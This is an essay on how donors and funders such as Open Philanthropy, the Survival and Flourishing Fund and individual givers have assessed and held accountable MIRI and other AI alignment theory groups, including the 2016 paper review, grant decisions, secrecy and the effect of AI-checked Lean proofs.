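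MIRI sent Open Philanthropy five papers or results from the previous 18 months, all from agent foundations. Four dealt with uncertainty about mathematical facts and one with how a system can trust reasoning like its own. Open Philanthropy's four technical advisors were Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, and two of them read each of the four written papers. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student served as outside reviewers. MIRI had not yet written up the fifth result, logical induction, and wanted to keep it confidential. It therefore presented the result to Christiano and Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk, and only they assessed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda. Staff and advisors then met for a day to compare their impressions.

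Overall, the reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years, and its advisors thought a supervised student would have done substantially more. The exception was a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on self-trust in theorem-proving software. Its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written it.

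The advisors generally didn't think that solving MIRI's problems would be crucial for reducing the risk from AI. They agreed most strongly that this research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to AI that transformed the world within 20 years. Ten years later, all the leading AI systems are built on deep learning, so events have moved towards the scenario in which the advisors expected the theory to help least.

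### What the reviewers and MIRI disagreed about

One outside reviewer reported several problems in the proof of a paper's main theorem and said that its validity could not be established, though it could probably be repaired. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (Soares, 2016), Nate Soares agreed that the proof was "a bit lax", and MIRI published clarifications. The review worked as a check on the theorem's correctness, but the argument about relevance was much harder to settle.

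The paper on self-trust, for example, is about a program that tries to prove, before replacing itself with an improved version, that whatever the new version proves will be true. Results in logic that go back to Kurt Gödel show that a consistent system can't prove this about a system as strong as itself. One reviewer saw an easy way around this, which was to give the first version axioms strong enough to trust a thousand successors, the second version axioms strong enough to trust 999, and so on.

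Soares replied that this helped in a sense but missed the underlying problem. MIRI studied such machines, which it had no plan to build, because their failure showed that the best mathematical account of reasoning could not handle a reasoner that thinks about itself. The reviewer also expected real AI systems to rely mostly on rules of thumb and little on proof. Soares answered that if the rules approximate an ideal that doesn't work, they probably won't work very well either. But he accepted that people more or less manage to trust themselves without solving the problem, which is some evidence that a machine could too.

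Another reviewer cared more about whether a particular system was behaving reasonably now than about what an ideal system would do eventually. This reviewer's example of good research was double Q-learning, a correction to Q-learning, which is a common method by which software learns which situations lead to rewards. Q-learning tends to overestimate rewards because it picks the highest of several noisy estimates. Double Q-learning reduces this error and had improved the performance of real systems.

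Soares thought such work was worthwhile but said that ordinary machine-learning researchers would do it without MIRI. He traced the disagreement to two larger questions: how hard it would be to make AI safe without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and how far basic research could change which kind of AI people built first. MIRI used the dispute to raise money. *MIRI Update and Fundraising Case* presents the dispute as a way to explain MIRI's approach and argues that alignment could prove many times harder than building AI, a claim that even a careful reading of the five papers could not have settled.

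### MIRI's predictions

Before the reviews came in, Nick Beckstead, the main investigator for the grant, asked MIRI to predict them. Soares gave these probabilities for the outside reviewers' verdicts on each written paper.

| Paper | Good | Middling | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* | 8% | 57% | 35% |
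| *Optimal Predictors* | 25% | 35% | 40% |
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 10% | 65% | 25% |

By these figures, someone who reviewed all four papers would on average call fewer than one of them good. Soares correctly predicted that most reviewers would be unimpressed. His predictions were most clearly wrong in two cases. *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, by Fallenstein and Kumar, had the best reception, and a reviewer found a serious gap in the second paper, although Soares had said he would be quite surprised if anyone called the result incorrect.

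The forecast shows that MIRI knew how its work looked to outsiders. It doesn't show that the work was better than it looked, because a group that had achieved very little could have made the same forecast. MIRI also expected a lukewarm response whether or not it had made substantial progress, unless the reviewers had time for much longer discussions. If so, the poor reviews were weak evidence against MIRI, but donors also had no practical way to learn from outside experts whether the research was going well.

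### Whether the papers were a fair sample

Soares agreed that two of the papers were not very compelling by themselves. *Inductive Coherence* described a way to assign probabilities consistent with logic, so that the probabilities of two claims that can't both be true never add up to more than 100 percent. *Asymptotic Convergence* described a way to learn from observed patterns, such as how often each digit appears in π. The proof in the second paper had taken less than a week.

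MIRI cared about the two papers because the simplest ways to achieve these abilities conflicted. Its attempts to combine them led to logical induction. Reviewers who judged each paper separately could easily miss this connection, and the outside reviewers didn't see the result that made the earlier work worthwhile.

On the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic said that MIRI should have sent the papers that academics would find most impressive. MIRI replied that it had sent one, about agents that must predict each other's behaviour. Soares had given it at least a 40 percent chance of a good review, but Open Philanthropy left it out because it didn't fit the selection criteria. Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that favoured newer staff because it wanted to know what an additional researcher might contribute. It also wanted to avoid conflicts of interest over MIRI's earlier collaborations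 with Christiano.

Soares also thought there had been an honest misunderstanding. He had tried to warn Open Philanthropy that these papers were a poor guide to MIRI's technical ability. Its staff took him to mean only that the outside reviews would be a poor guide, so they gave a lot of weight to the advisors' opinions of the same papers.

The sample therefore probably made MIRI look somewhat worse than it was. But the critic doubted that MIRI could have had a fairer hearing. Dewey and Christiano had both worked with it before, and if 100 hours had not convinced Dewey, a typical AI researcher was unlikely to be convinced either. Soares took much of the blame for this. He said he had assumed Dewey understood him, and had discovered halfway through the process how often Dewey had not.

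Owen Cotton-Barratt, who gave to MIRI that year, at first thought the comparison with a graduate student was unfair. If he had left a bright student alone for that long and got back what MIRI had produced, he would have been delighted. He thought the reviewers had measured how hard the theorems were to prove, while he cared about whether MIRI was building a useful theory. One of the advisors showed him that reviewers had asked about that too, for example by questioning why *Inductive Coherence* required the particular properties it did.

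Cotton-Barratt accepted the correction but still gave MIRI the benefit of the doubt. MIRI might be building something useful and explaining it badly, or it might not be building anything useful. He thought Open Philanthropy was more inclined than he was to suspect that work had little value if MIRI couldn't explain why it mattered.

### Why Open Philanthropy gave $500,000

Open Philanthropy had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. It decided against this mainly because of the review. It thought it could defend any sum from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and chose $500,000 because that best expressed its attitude. This was a little less than MIRI's autumn appeal raised from donors.

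Open Philanthropy gave MIRI some money partly because it doubted its own judgement. Few people were qualified to assess the work, and Christiano, the advisor who had thought about these problems longest, tended to be the most optimistic. The research could be very valuable if he was right, and traditional funders were unlikely to pay for it. Open Philanthropy also thought MIRI would bring new researchers and more varied ideas into a small field, and hoped a new machine-learning programme might produce better work.

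Open Philanthropy also considered reasons that had little to do with the quality of the theory. MIRI had written in depth about the difficulty of giving AI the right values as early as 2001, and the advisors and decision-makers generally agreed that it deserved some support for this. Open Philanthropy also wanted to compensate MIRI's senior staff for the large amount of time they had spent on the review. But it thought MIRI's undiplomatic manner had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem.

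Open Philanthropy's grant to MIRI fell well short of endorsing agent foundations. Open Philanthropy expected to renew the grant after a year, but said that to renew it again after about two years, it would probably need a stronger and more easily evaluated case for the theory, impressive machine-learning results, or some new kind of benefit. Most individual donors never set MIRI conditions like these.

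### Dewey's estimate and the larger grant of 2017

In 2017 Dewey published his own view of the research, warning that his colleagues, the advisors and MIRI disagreed with parts of it. In his summary, MIRI argued that people will at some point be unable to correct a very capable AI. It expected designers without a satisfactory account of how the AI should reason to make many mistakes, and even small ones could be catastrophic. It concluded that designers should understand reasoning before they build the machine. Soares compared these mistakes to a choice the designers of the C programming language made in the early 1970s about how to mark the end of a piece of text. That choice seemed minor, but it still causes security flaws.

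Dewey accepted much of this but doubted that MIRI's theory would provide the understanding. He knew of no case where a complete mathematical ideal of reasoning had helped anyone design or repair a real AI system. He also thought it more promising to train AI systems to reason in ways that people approve of. He thought a mature version of MIRI's theory had about a 20 percent chance of significantly helping people build safe AI if hardly anyone did other alignment research. Other approaches might make the theory unnecessary, so he lowered his final estimate to about 10 percent.

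Few AI researchers had taken up the theory, and Dewey also counted this against it, though he knew that experts can overlook good work. He was fairly sure that MIRI's decision theory was a significant advance in philosophy, even though few professional philosophers supported it. But a few philosophers who had studied that work closely had vouched for it, and he had no similar testimony from AI researchers about the rest of agent foundations.

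Dewey's 10 percent chance of significant help, which sounds high when the stakes are human survival, was for research that had already reached a high level of maturity. A donor would still have to estimate how likely MIRI was to get it there, and how much an extra dollar would contribute. Dewey also based the figure partly on trust in MIRI's researchers, who were much more confident in the theory than he was. Because they were thoughtful and had a good record, he believed it would be wrong to give only a 1 percent chance that their view was closer to the truth than his. He thought MIRI was already about the right size to continue the research, and was ambivalent about paying for it to grow.

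In October 2017, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year. It renewed its support sooner than expected, largely because of a very positive review of logical induction from a machine-learning researcher with an outstanding reputation in the field and an interest in AI safety. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone comparable who was so excited about MIRI's technical work. It had also made several other AI safety grants by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like an outsized endorsement.

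So a theorem that had made no visible difference to MIRI's autumn 2016 appeal helped to bring in $3.75 million a year later. But one expert's enthusiasm is limited evidence, and it is weaker the more experts the funder asked. If each expert has a 5 percent chance of loving a result that will never be useful, a funder who asks twelve of them has a 46 percent chance of finding at least one admirer. Open Philanthropy remained sceptical on balance, but thought there was now a much more robust case that the research had a real chance of proving extremely valuable.

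### Larger grants, less explanation

Open Philanthropy added a two-year grant to MIRI in 2019 and increased it that November. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, which pays for many of Open Philanthropy's grants, lists the amount as $2,652,500. In 2020, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $7,703,750, its largest grant to the organization. According to MIRI (2020), this and the remainder of the 2019 grant came to $4.38 million a year for two years, about 60 percent of its expected budget. About $1.46 million of the 2020 grant came from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, so cryptocurrency money also reached MIRI through Open Philanthropy.

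For both grants, a committee set the amount by combining its members' judgements. Open Philanthropy said it saw the main pros and cons much as before and referred readers to its earlier explanations. By then MIRI was keeping most of its new results private. The favourable review of 2017 had partly supplied the stronger case that Open Philanthropy asked for in 2016, but Open Philanthropy cited no further evidence about the theory in its public reasons for the two later grants. Its 2020 grant came with only a few sentences of explanation, though it was fifteen times the size of the $500,000 grant it had once published with pages of criticism.

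Open Philanthropy's 2020 grant to MIRI appears to have been its last. Ten months later, MIRI announced that its newer research had largely failed, which would be a natural reason to stop. But MIRI also received about $20 million in cryptocurrency in 2021 and needed help much less, so the end of the grants is weak evidence that Open Philanthropy had given up on the theory. Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI about $14.6 million from 2016 to 2020, slightly less than the anonymous donor gave in 2021 without publishing any reasons.

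### How good a comparison this is

Checking MIRI's research clearly affected Open Philanthropy's behaviour. In 2016 it gave a third of the annual sum it had considered, and in 2017 it gave more after a favourable expert opinion. It also told other donors what it had found. But despite its doubts about the research's value, Open Philanthropy still became MIRI's largest supporter for several years. A duty to check the research would therefore probably not have stopped individuals from funding MIRI, at least if they had weighed the evidence as Open Philanthropy did.

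Professional funders might well have decided as individual donors did, because the two groups had a lot in common. Open Philanthropy regarded MIRI as part of the effective altruism community and listed their shared values as a point in its favour. Beckstead had defended long-shot giving against Karnofsky in 2010, and Dewey had been a MIRI research associate. Staff had to justify their decisions to each other and to very few funders, but not to voters, taxpayers or a university. Tuna had read a draft of Karnofsky's 2012 critique, so she had known about the objections to MIRI for years.

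The outside academics came closest to an independent check, but Open Philanthropy asked them only whether the results were new, hard to obtain and useful for understanding reasoning. It left its own advisors, who already took the risk from AI seriously, to judge whether the work would reduce that risk. A better comparison would be a national science agency that asked mathematicians and AI researchers with no prior commitment to the cause whether to fund MIRI at all.

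## How accountable donor-funded theory can be

Before its first grant to MIRI, Open Philanthropy could ask for papers, predictions and a confidential look at an unpublished theorem. An individual donating $1,000 to the same research could not expect MIRI to provide these.

Accountability has three separate parts: a research group explains what it does with the money and why, it lets outsiders examine the work itself, and it loses something if it does badly. The law gives ordinary donors little power to insist on any of these, so they get only what they can negotiate.

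Any donor can ask a charity for reasons, and a charity that wants gifts will usually offer some. Letting a donor inspect the work takes up researchers' time, so they are likely to do it only for someone who might give a lot. A donor's power to impose consequences depends on how much money they can withdraw. MIRI expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025, so losing a yearly gift of $1,000 would cost it a little over an hour's spending.

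Large gifts can remove the consequences of failing to convince donors. MIRI held no fundraisers between 2019 and 2025, which it attributes to the support it received in 2020 and 2021. MIRI says its 2025 appeal and the two large gifts that followed roughly tripled its reserves. Larks, the donor who published yearly reviews of AI safety groups, had warned in 2018 that reserves free an organisation from having to convince donors of its value. Larks thought reserves covering one year's spending were plenty, while MIRI aims for at least two years' so that it can hire people and start long projects. Both have a point, because large reserves let theorists work on a problem that may take ten years, but also keep funding them if the work is going nowhere.

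Even donors who could impose consequences often don't. *Most donors get risk wrong* contrasts them with venture investors, who see prices and quickly drop failing companies. Donors have no prices to show them that a grant is failing, so they need someone to monitor it. They also dislike admitting a mistake or letting down a favourite charity.

### Paying for research that nobody can see

MIRI's 2018 secrecy policy left Larks with almost nothing to review and a dilemma about funding secret research. If donors pay people who say their work is vital but too dangerous to publish, charlatans can say the same and get paid too. But if donors refuse, researchers who need an income have a reason to publish ideas that might help someone build a dangerous AI.

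Larks gave several explanations for a group's silence besides danger. The group might have failed to produce anything publishable, it might enjoy believing that it had exciting secrets, or it might be hiding something bad. A donor could not tell from the silence which explanation was true. Two years later, MIRI reported that its main secret programme had largely failed, so the first explanation was probably closest to the truth.

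As one remedy, Larks considered leaving secret research to people of exceptional integrity, whose moral code donors understood and trusted. Larks didn't think MIRI's staff met that standard, and doubted that the staff of many other groups did. But integrity protects donors only from being cheated, and Larks noted in 2019 that many talented, reclusive teams in history had spent years on pointless work.

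Large donors could also read the secret work and vouch for it to everyone else. MIRI did something like this in 2016, when it showed logical induction in confidence to two people advising Open Philanthropy. Both could follow the mathematics because they had worked with MIRI before, but that also meant they were not fully independent. Someone who vouches for secret research can't tell small donors what was good about it, so small donors end up trusting a large donor they don't know instead of the researchers. Larks pointed out that a charity with a satisfied large donor may also decide it no longer needs small ones.

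Larks also wondered whether staff might leak evidence of wrongdoing while keeping dangerous ideas secret. That could work for theft, since an employee can report missing money without revealing any research. But a researcher who concluded that the whole programme was pointless would have no misconduct to report, and couldn't argue this publicly without describing the research.

### Ways to check published work

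Donors have more options when they can see the research.

| Device | What it can check | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staged or capped gifts | Nothing alone, but the donor gets a date to reconsider | Researchers can't plan as far ahead |
| Forecasts recorded in advance | Whether a group knows its own chances | Years of waiting for enough outcomes |
| Paid outside review | Correctness and originality, with opinions on relevance | Fees, and a lot of the researchers' time |
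| Prizes | Whether someone solved a stated problem | Someone has to state it precisely |
| Payment after success | Whether finished work looks useful | Researchers have no income in the meantime |
| Pooled funds | Whether several evaluators agree | Evaluators' time, and the donor's control |
| Withholding money | Nothing alone, but it puts pressure on the group | Good work may stop |

Open Philanthropy paid its 2017 grant to MIRI over three years. *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* included the next $1.25 million instalment in MIRI's budget, and projected that the instalment and reserves would leave about nine months' spending at the start of 2019. A funder will find it hard to refuse an instalment when the recipient has already hired people in expectation of it. The yearly cap on the 2021 cryptocurrency gift slowed MIRI's spending but didn't depend on results.

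The benefit of giving in stages depends on how well the review between stages distinguishes good programmes from bad ones. Suppose a donor plans to give $1 million a year for three years to a programme with a 20 percent chance of being good. A review after the first year passes 90 percent of good programmes and 50 percent of bad ones, and the donor stops if the programme fails. On average the donor spends $2.16 million instead of $3 million, and a programme that passes has a 31 percent chance of being good. If the review can't tell good theory from bad, that chance stays at 20 percent.

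Recorded forecasts have a similar weakness. Soares's predictions in 2016, for example, were about reviewers' opinions rather than the risk from AI. In 2025 a MIRI employee said that the group's projects seemed to succeed about as often as it expected. To check this, donors would need a long list of its forecasts and their outcomes. If a group gives each of 20 projects a 10 percent chance of success and is right, there is a 12 percent chance that all 20 fail. If the true chance of success is only 2 percent, there is a 67 percent chance that they all fail. Twenty failures would be decent evidence of overconfidence, but a small theory group might need decades to attempt 20 serious projects.

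Outside review has the best record of affecting funding, since Open Philanthropy cut its planned grant by two thirds after the 2016 review. Larks sensibly suggested that new groups should get their money from people who know them well, then turn to the wider public as they build up a record that strangers can check, much as start-ups do when they sell shares. MIRI did the reverse in 2018. It was 18 years old and still asking the public for money, but it began to publish less.

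Prizes need well-defined problems, and theorists have begun to supply some. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* starts from Timothy Gowers's idea that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason behind it. The Center, a theory group founded by Paul Christiano, turned this idea into a formal conjecture that people could try to prove or disprove. Other researchers have since proposed a kind of neural network to test it on. A prize for a proof would go to the right person, but the proof wouldn't settle whether the conjecture helps anyone understand a real AI. In 2022 the Center ran a contest on a vaguer problem, how to get an AI to report what it knows. The Center rewarded dozens of promising proposals, though none solved the problem, and its own researchers had to decide what counted as promising.

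Paying researchers after they succeed, which Larks planned to try in 2018, suits people who would have done the work anyway. But someone who needs $100,000 for a year's research and has a 10 percent chance of success would need a $1 million reward to break even on average, and would still have to cover living expenses during the year.

Vanessa Kosoy's *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents* asked donors on the funding site Manifund to pay for a third researcher for about a year at her small theory group, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL). It listed ways the project might fail: CORAL might not find anyone suitable, the new researcher might not be good enough, or the research direction might not work. The request raised nothing, but CORAL had other funding. It had spent about $400,000 in the past year, which came from MIRI, the British government's research agency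 ARIA, two grantmaking funds and a donor lottery.

A donor lottery addresses the problem that no small donor gains enough from a review to make one worthwhile. If 500 people each put in $1,000 and one of them, drawn at random, decides where the $500,000 goes, each still controls $1,000 on average, but the winner has a good reason to spend weeks investigating.

### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

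The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose usual funder is Jaan Tallinn, also supported CORAL. It combines the judgements of several evaluators, called recommenders. *The Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open* explains that each recommender estimates how much good each applicant could do with more money, then revises the estimates after talking to the others. A recommender might value a theory group's first $200,000 highly and its next $200,000 at a third as much, so the second sum may do more good elsewhere. The funders use a similar method to decide how far to defer to each recommender. In the round covered by that announcement, they could also adjust the final grants.

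The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to distribute $10 million to $20 million in the main track of its 2026 round, with six recommenders. It also promised to consider eligible applications in two smaller tracks, on freedom and fairness. A group with an unusual idea therefore has several chances to convince somebody. However, the recommenders are less independent of the field than one might expect from a group of six, because the Fund asked people on LessWrong to suggest recommenders. Their estimates are still opinions about usefulness.

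The Fund's 2025 grant to MIRI shows how donors and evaluators can rely on each other's judgment. The Fund offered to match donations to MIRI up to $1.6 million, and donors gave enough for MIRI to receive the full amount. Donors could take the offer as a sign that experts approved of MIRI, while the Fund let donations determine the size of its grant.

### Keeping the money back

In 2012 Karnofsky hoped that his critique would produce arguments that changed his mind, push MIRI to improve, or free its donors' money for something better. He suggested keeping that money in a dedicated fund in the meantime.

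MIRI did improve, but its leaders disagreed about whether it had needed more money to do so. In the comments on Karnofsky's critique, Yudkowsky wrote that the improvements could not have happened without more funding than in earlier years. Muehlhauser, who had made many of them, doubted this because several had cost very little. For example, when he became director he phoned MIRI's advisers, and most told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice. Yudkowsky replied that the money had let MIRI survive long enough to find Muehlhauser, and to keep paying him before anyone knew he would run it. If donors had withheld money, MIRI might have made the cheap improvements sooner, or it might have closed before Muehlhauser arrived.

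A LessWrong reader asked Karnofsky how likely it was that a better organisation would appear within five or ten years if MIRI's donors saved their money. A plausible candidate appeared in 2016, when Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and a donor who had waited could have funded it instead. But MIRI had helped to build the field that the new centre joined, so if every donor had waited, such an organisation might have been less likely to appear.

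Waiting is also riskier now. *Donation timing under uncertainty about AI timelines*, written by a donor, assumes that gifts will stop mattering once AI has transformed the world, and considers how fast to spend a donor-advised fund before then. If the chance of that transformation is 1 percent a year, money saved for ten years has a 90 percent chance of still being useful. At 20 percent a year, money saved for three years has a 51 percent chance, and the investments would have to grow by 25 percent a year to make up for the risk.

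Large donors disagree about this too. According to *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence*, the philosopher Will MacAskill suggested in a draft that a large donor might give away about 5 percent of their current philanthropic budget by the end of 2029. His critics preferred 30 to 50 percent, partly because they expect other donors made rich by AI to arrive later. A donor who agrees with the critics can't use Karnofsky's remedy for long.

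### What computer-checked proofs change

In 2016 it took an expert reviewer to find a gap in one of MIRI's proofs. Researchers can now have AI agents translate a proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematical Research* describes two such projects. One took 10 days and cost about $6,300 in AI fees, and the other took 35 days and cost about $15,000.

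Finding proofs has also become cheap. Willison (2026) reported that OpenAI had spent less than $2,000 each to solve ten problems that had gone at least a decade without progress on the main result, and that it had published Lean versions of the proofs. He noted that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had spent that money on without success.

The same methods have reached alignment theory. Kosoy studies programs that predict the next letter of a sequence while making few mistakes. She compared two ways of describing a sequence briefly. The first builds it by interleaving shorter sequences until one runs out, so abc, AB and 1234 become aA1bB2c. The second copies letters from evenly spaced positions to later evenly spaced positions.

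Kosoy had an efficient predictor whose mistakes were limited by the size of the shortest copying description. She proved that, for a sequence of *n* letters, the ratio of this size to that of the shortest interleaving description grows no faster than the cube root of *n*, and asked whether this was the best possible limit.

Mayer (2026) answered in *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* that it was not. The ratio is never more than twice the fourth root of *n*, and for some sequences it comes close to the fourth root. For a trillion letters, the cube root is 10,000 and the fourth root is 1,000. The result gives Kosoy's predictor a better guarantee but rules out the far stronger one she could have derived if the ratio had grown only about as fast as a power of log *n*.

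Mayer, who works at CORAL, chose the questions and decided which proofs to use. AI agents built on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models found the proofs, drafted the text, wrote the Lean code and reviewed each other's work. Three of four full audits by OpenAI's agent found errors that needed correcting. Lean has now checked every numbered statement and proof step of the paper's own argument, apart from some comparisons that depend on other people's results.

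A donor who can't follow any of this can still be almost certain that the theorem is true. A small doubt remains because the statement the computer checked may differ from what the author meant. *Lean Atlas* (2026) calls it semantic hallucination when an AI writes a formal statement that passes the check but doesn't match the original mathematics. Mayer therefore compared the main Lean statements with the text by hand. A Lean project may also cover only part of a paper. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) has many machine-checked results, but acknowledges that not all its statements have been formalised.

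The much larger gap is between the theorem and AI risk. Kosoy hopes that CORAL's theory will eventually let people prove that an alignment method works under clearly stated assumptions. A donor who expects Mayer's theorem to help reduce AI risk has to believe that predicting interleaved sequences matters for a general theory of learning, that the theory will describe real AI systems, that someone will use it to design a method, and that AI companies will adopt the method. Lean might one day check the proof that the method works, but it couldn't check whether the assumptions were true of an actual machine.

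Theorems about current systems shorten this chain but don't remove it. In *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (2026), a single AI agent proved results about attention, a central component of today's language models, to support research into how those models work. Researchers put considerable effort into defining the question and settling on a mathematical model to judge the answers against. A sceptic could accept every proof and still question whether that mathematical model left out something important.

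Proving a hard theorem used to be evidence of talent, which gave a donor some reason to trust the researchers' choice of problems. If an AI can find the proof for a few thousand dollars, the donor learns much less about the researchers from it. Their contribution is increasingly the choice of questions and definitions, which donors can't verify. A donor could ask an AI whether those choices are relevant, but would have no equivalent of Lean to check its answer.

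### What donors to MIRI are buying

During MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, a potential donor asked online for a list of its outputs and budgets over several years. A MIRI employee replied that MIRI didn't publish a complete list mainly because it wanted to be free to try unusual things, each with a small chance of success, without having to justify every one at length. The employee said fear of releasing dangerous ideas was not the main reason. Some donors, in the employee's account, are content to fund a mixture of experiments in which many fail and a few succeed spectacularly. Those who would rather buy a specific, known product should send MIRI less, the employee said, because it had never offered that and didn't intend to.

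The employee compared this to paying someone a salary because nobody can measure the value of each hour they work. The comparison is fair, but salaried staff usually have a manager who asks at the end of the year what they achieved. The potential donor similarly asked which projects had succeeded and how MIRI could tell.

Speaking personally, the employee called agent foundations and the 2025 book clear successes, and said a large research push had been a good bet but had produced essentially nothing. As evidence for agent foundations, the employee said its ideas had become basic to discussions of how AI agents work. An outsider could check this by reading the field's papers, but that influence isn't evidence that the risk has fallen. The employee also said that MIRI generally decides whether something is worth doing and then looks for the money.

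This was an honest answer, and anyone who donated after reading it knew what they were funding. It also left each donor to decide, with little new evidence, whether MIRI's judgement was good.

Another donor, whose money came from OpenAI shares, preferred to rely on their own judgement. They published a list of about $460,000 in grants made in 2025, including $100,000 from a budget Manifund had given them to distribute. The list included $20,000 for conferences on agent foundations. Looking back, the donor would have roughly halved a $100,000 grant to an organiser of research hackathons and would not have spent about $25,000 on a public debate.

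The donor had made those two grants because they seemed like things the AI safety community as a whole should fund. They concluded that they should instead back researchers whose thinking they knew from their own discussions, and they planned to spend most of the next year's budget on hiring research assistants. Few donors explain their mistakes so openly or know the research so well. But the plan depends on one person's taste, and the donor liked the idea of not answering to any outside funder. They also advised people with less than a few million dollars not to donate. If small donors took that advice, theorists would answer to an even smaller circle of rich insiders.

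### Freedom and public money

In the discussion of Karnofsky's critique, a commenter told a researcher connected with MIRI that every researcher dreams of such freedom and it was unclear why these projects deserved it. The researcher answered that some people liked their earlier papers and thought the topic was the most important in the world.

One good argument against supervising donor-funded theory more closely is that researchers who must produce checkable results will choose problems with checkable answers. An AI can now produce as many correct theorems as a funder wants. A theorist who is still working out the right question may have nothing to show for years, and a strict supervisor would probably stop funding that person first.

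Tax deductions make other taxpayers bear part of the cost of alignment theory they didn't choose to fund. Deductions also support operas and churches without requiring proof of their benefits, so it would be odd to demand proof that a theorem has made humanity safer. It is more reasonable to ask a theory group to publish what it worked on, roughly what each project cost, what it expected and what happened. MIRI used to do some of this when it graded its research every year.

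Secrecy is a poor reason to withhold all information about a project. The potential donor who questioned MIRI in 2025 suggested that, for projects too dangerous to describe, MIRI could still report the hours worked, the general type of project and whether it was still running. Those facts seem unlikely to help anyone build a dangerous machine.
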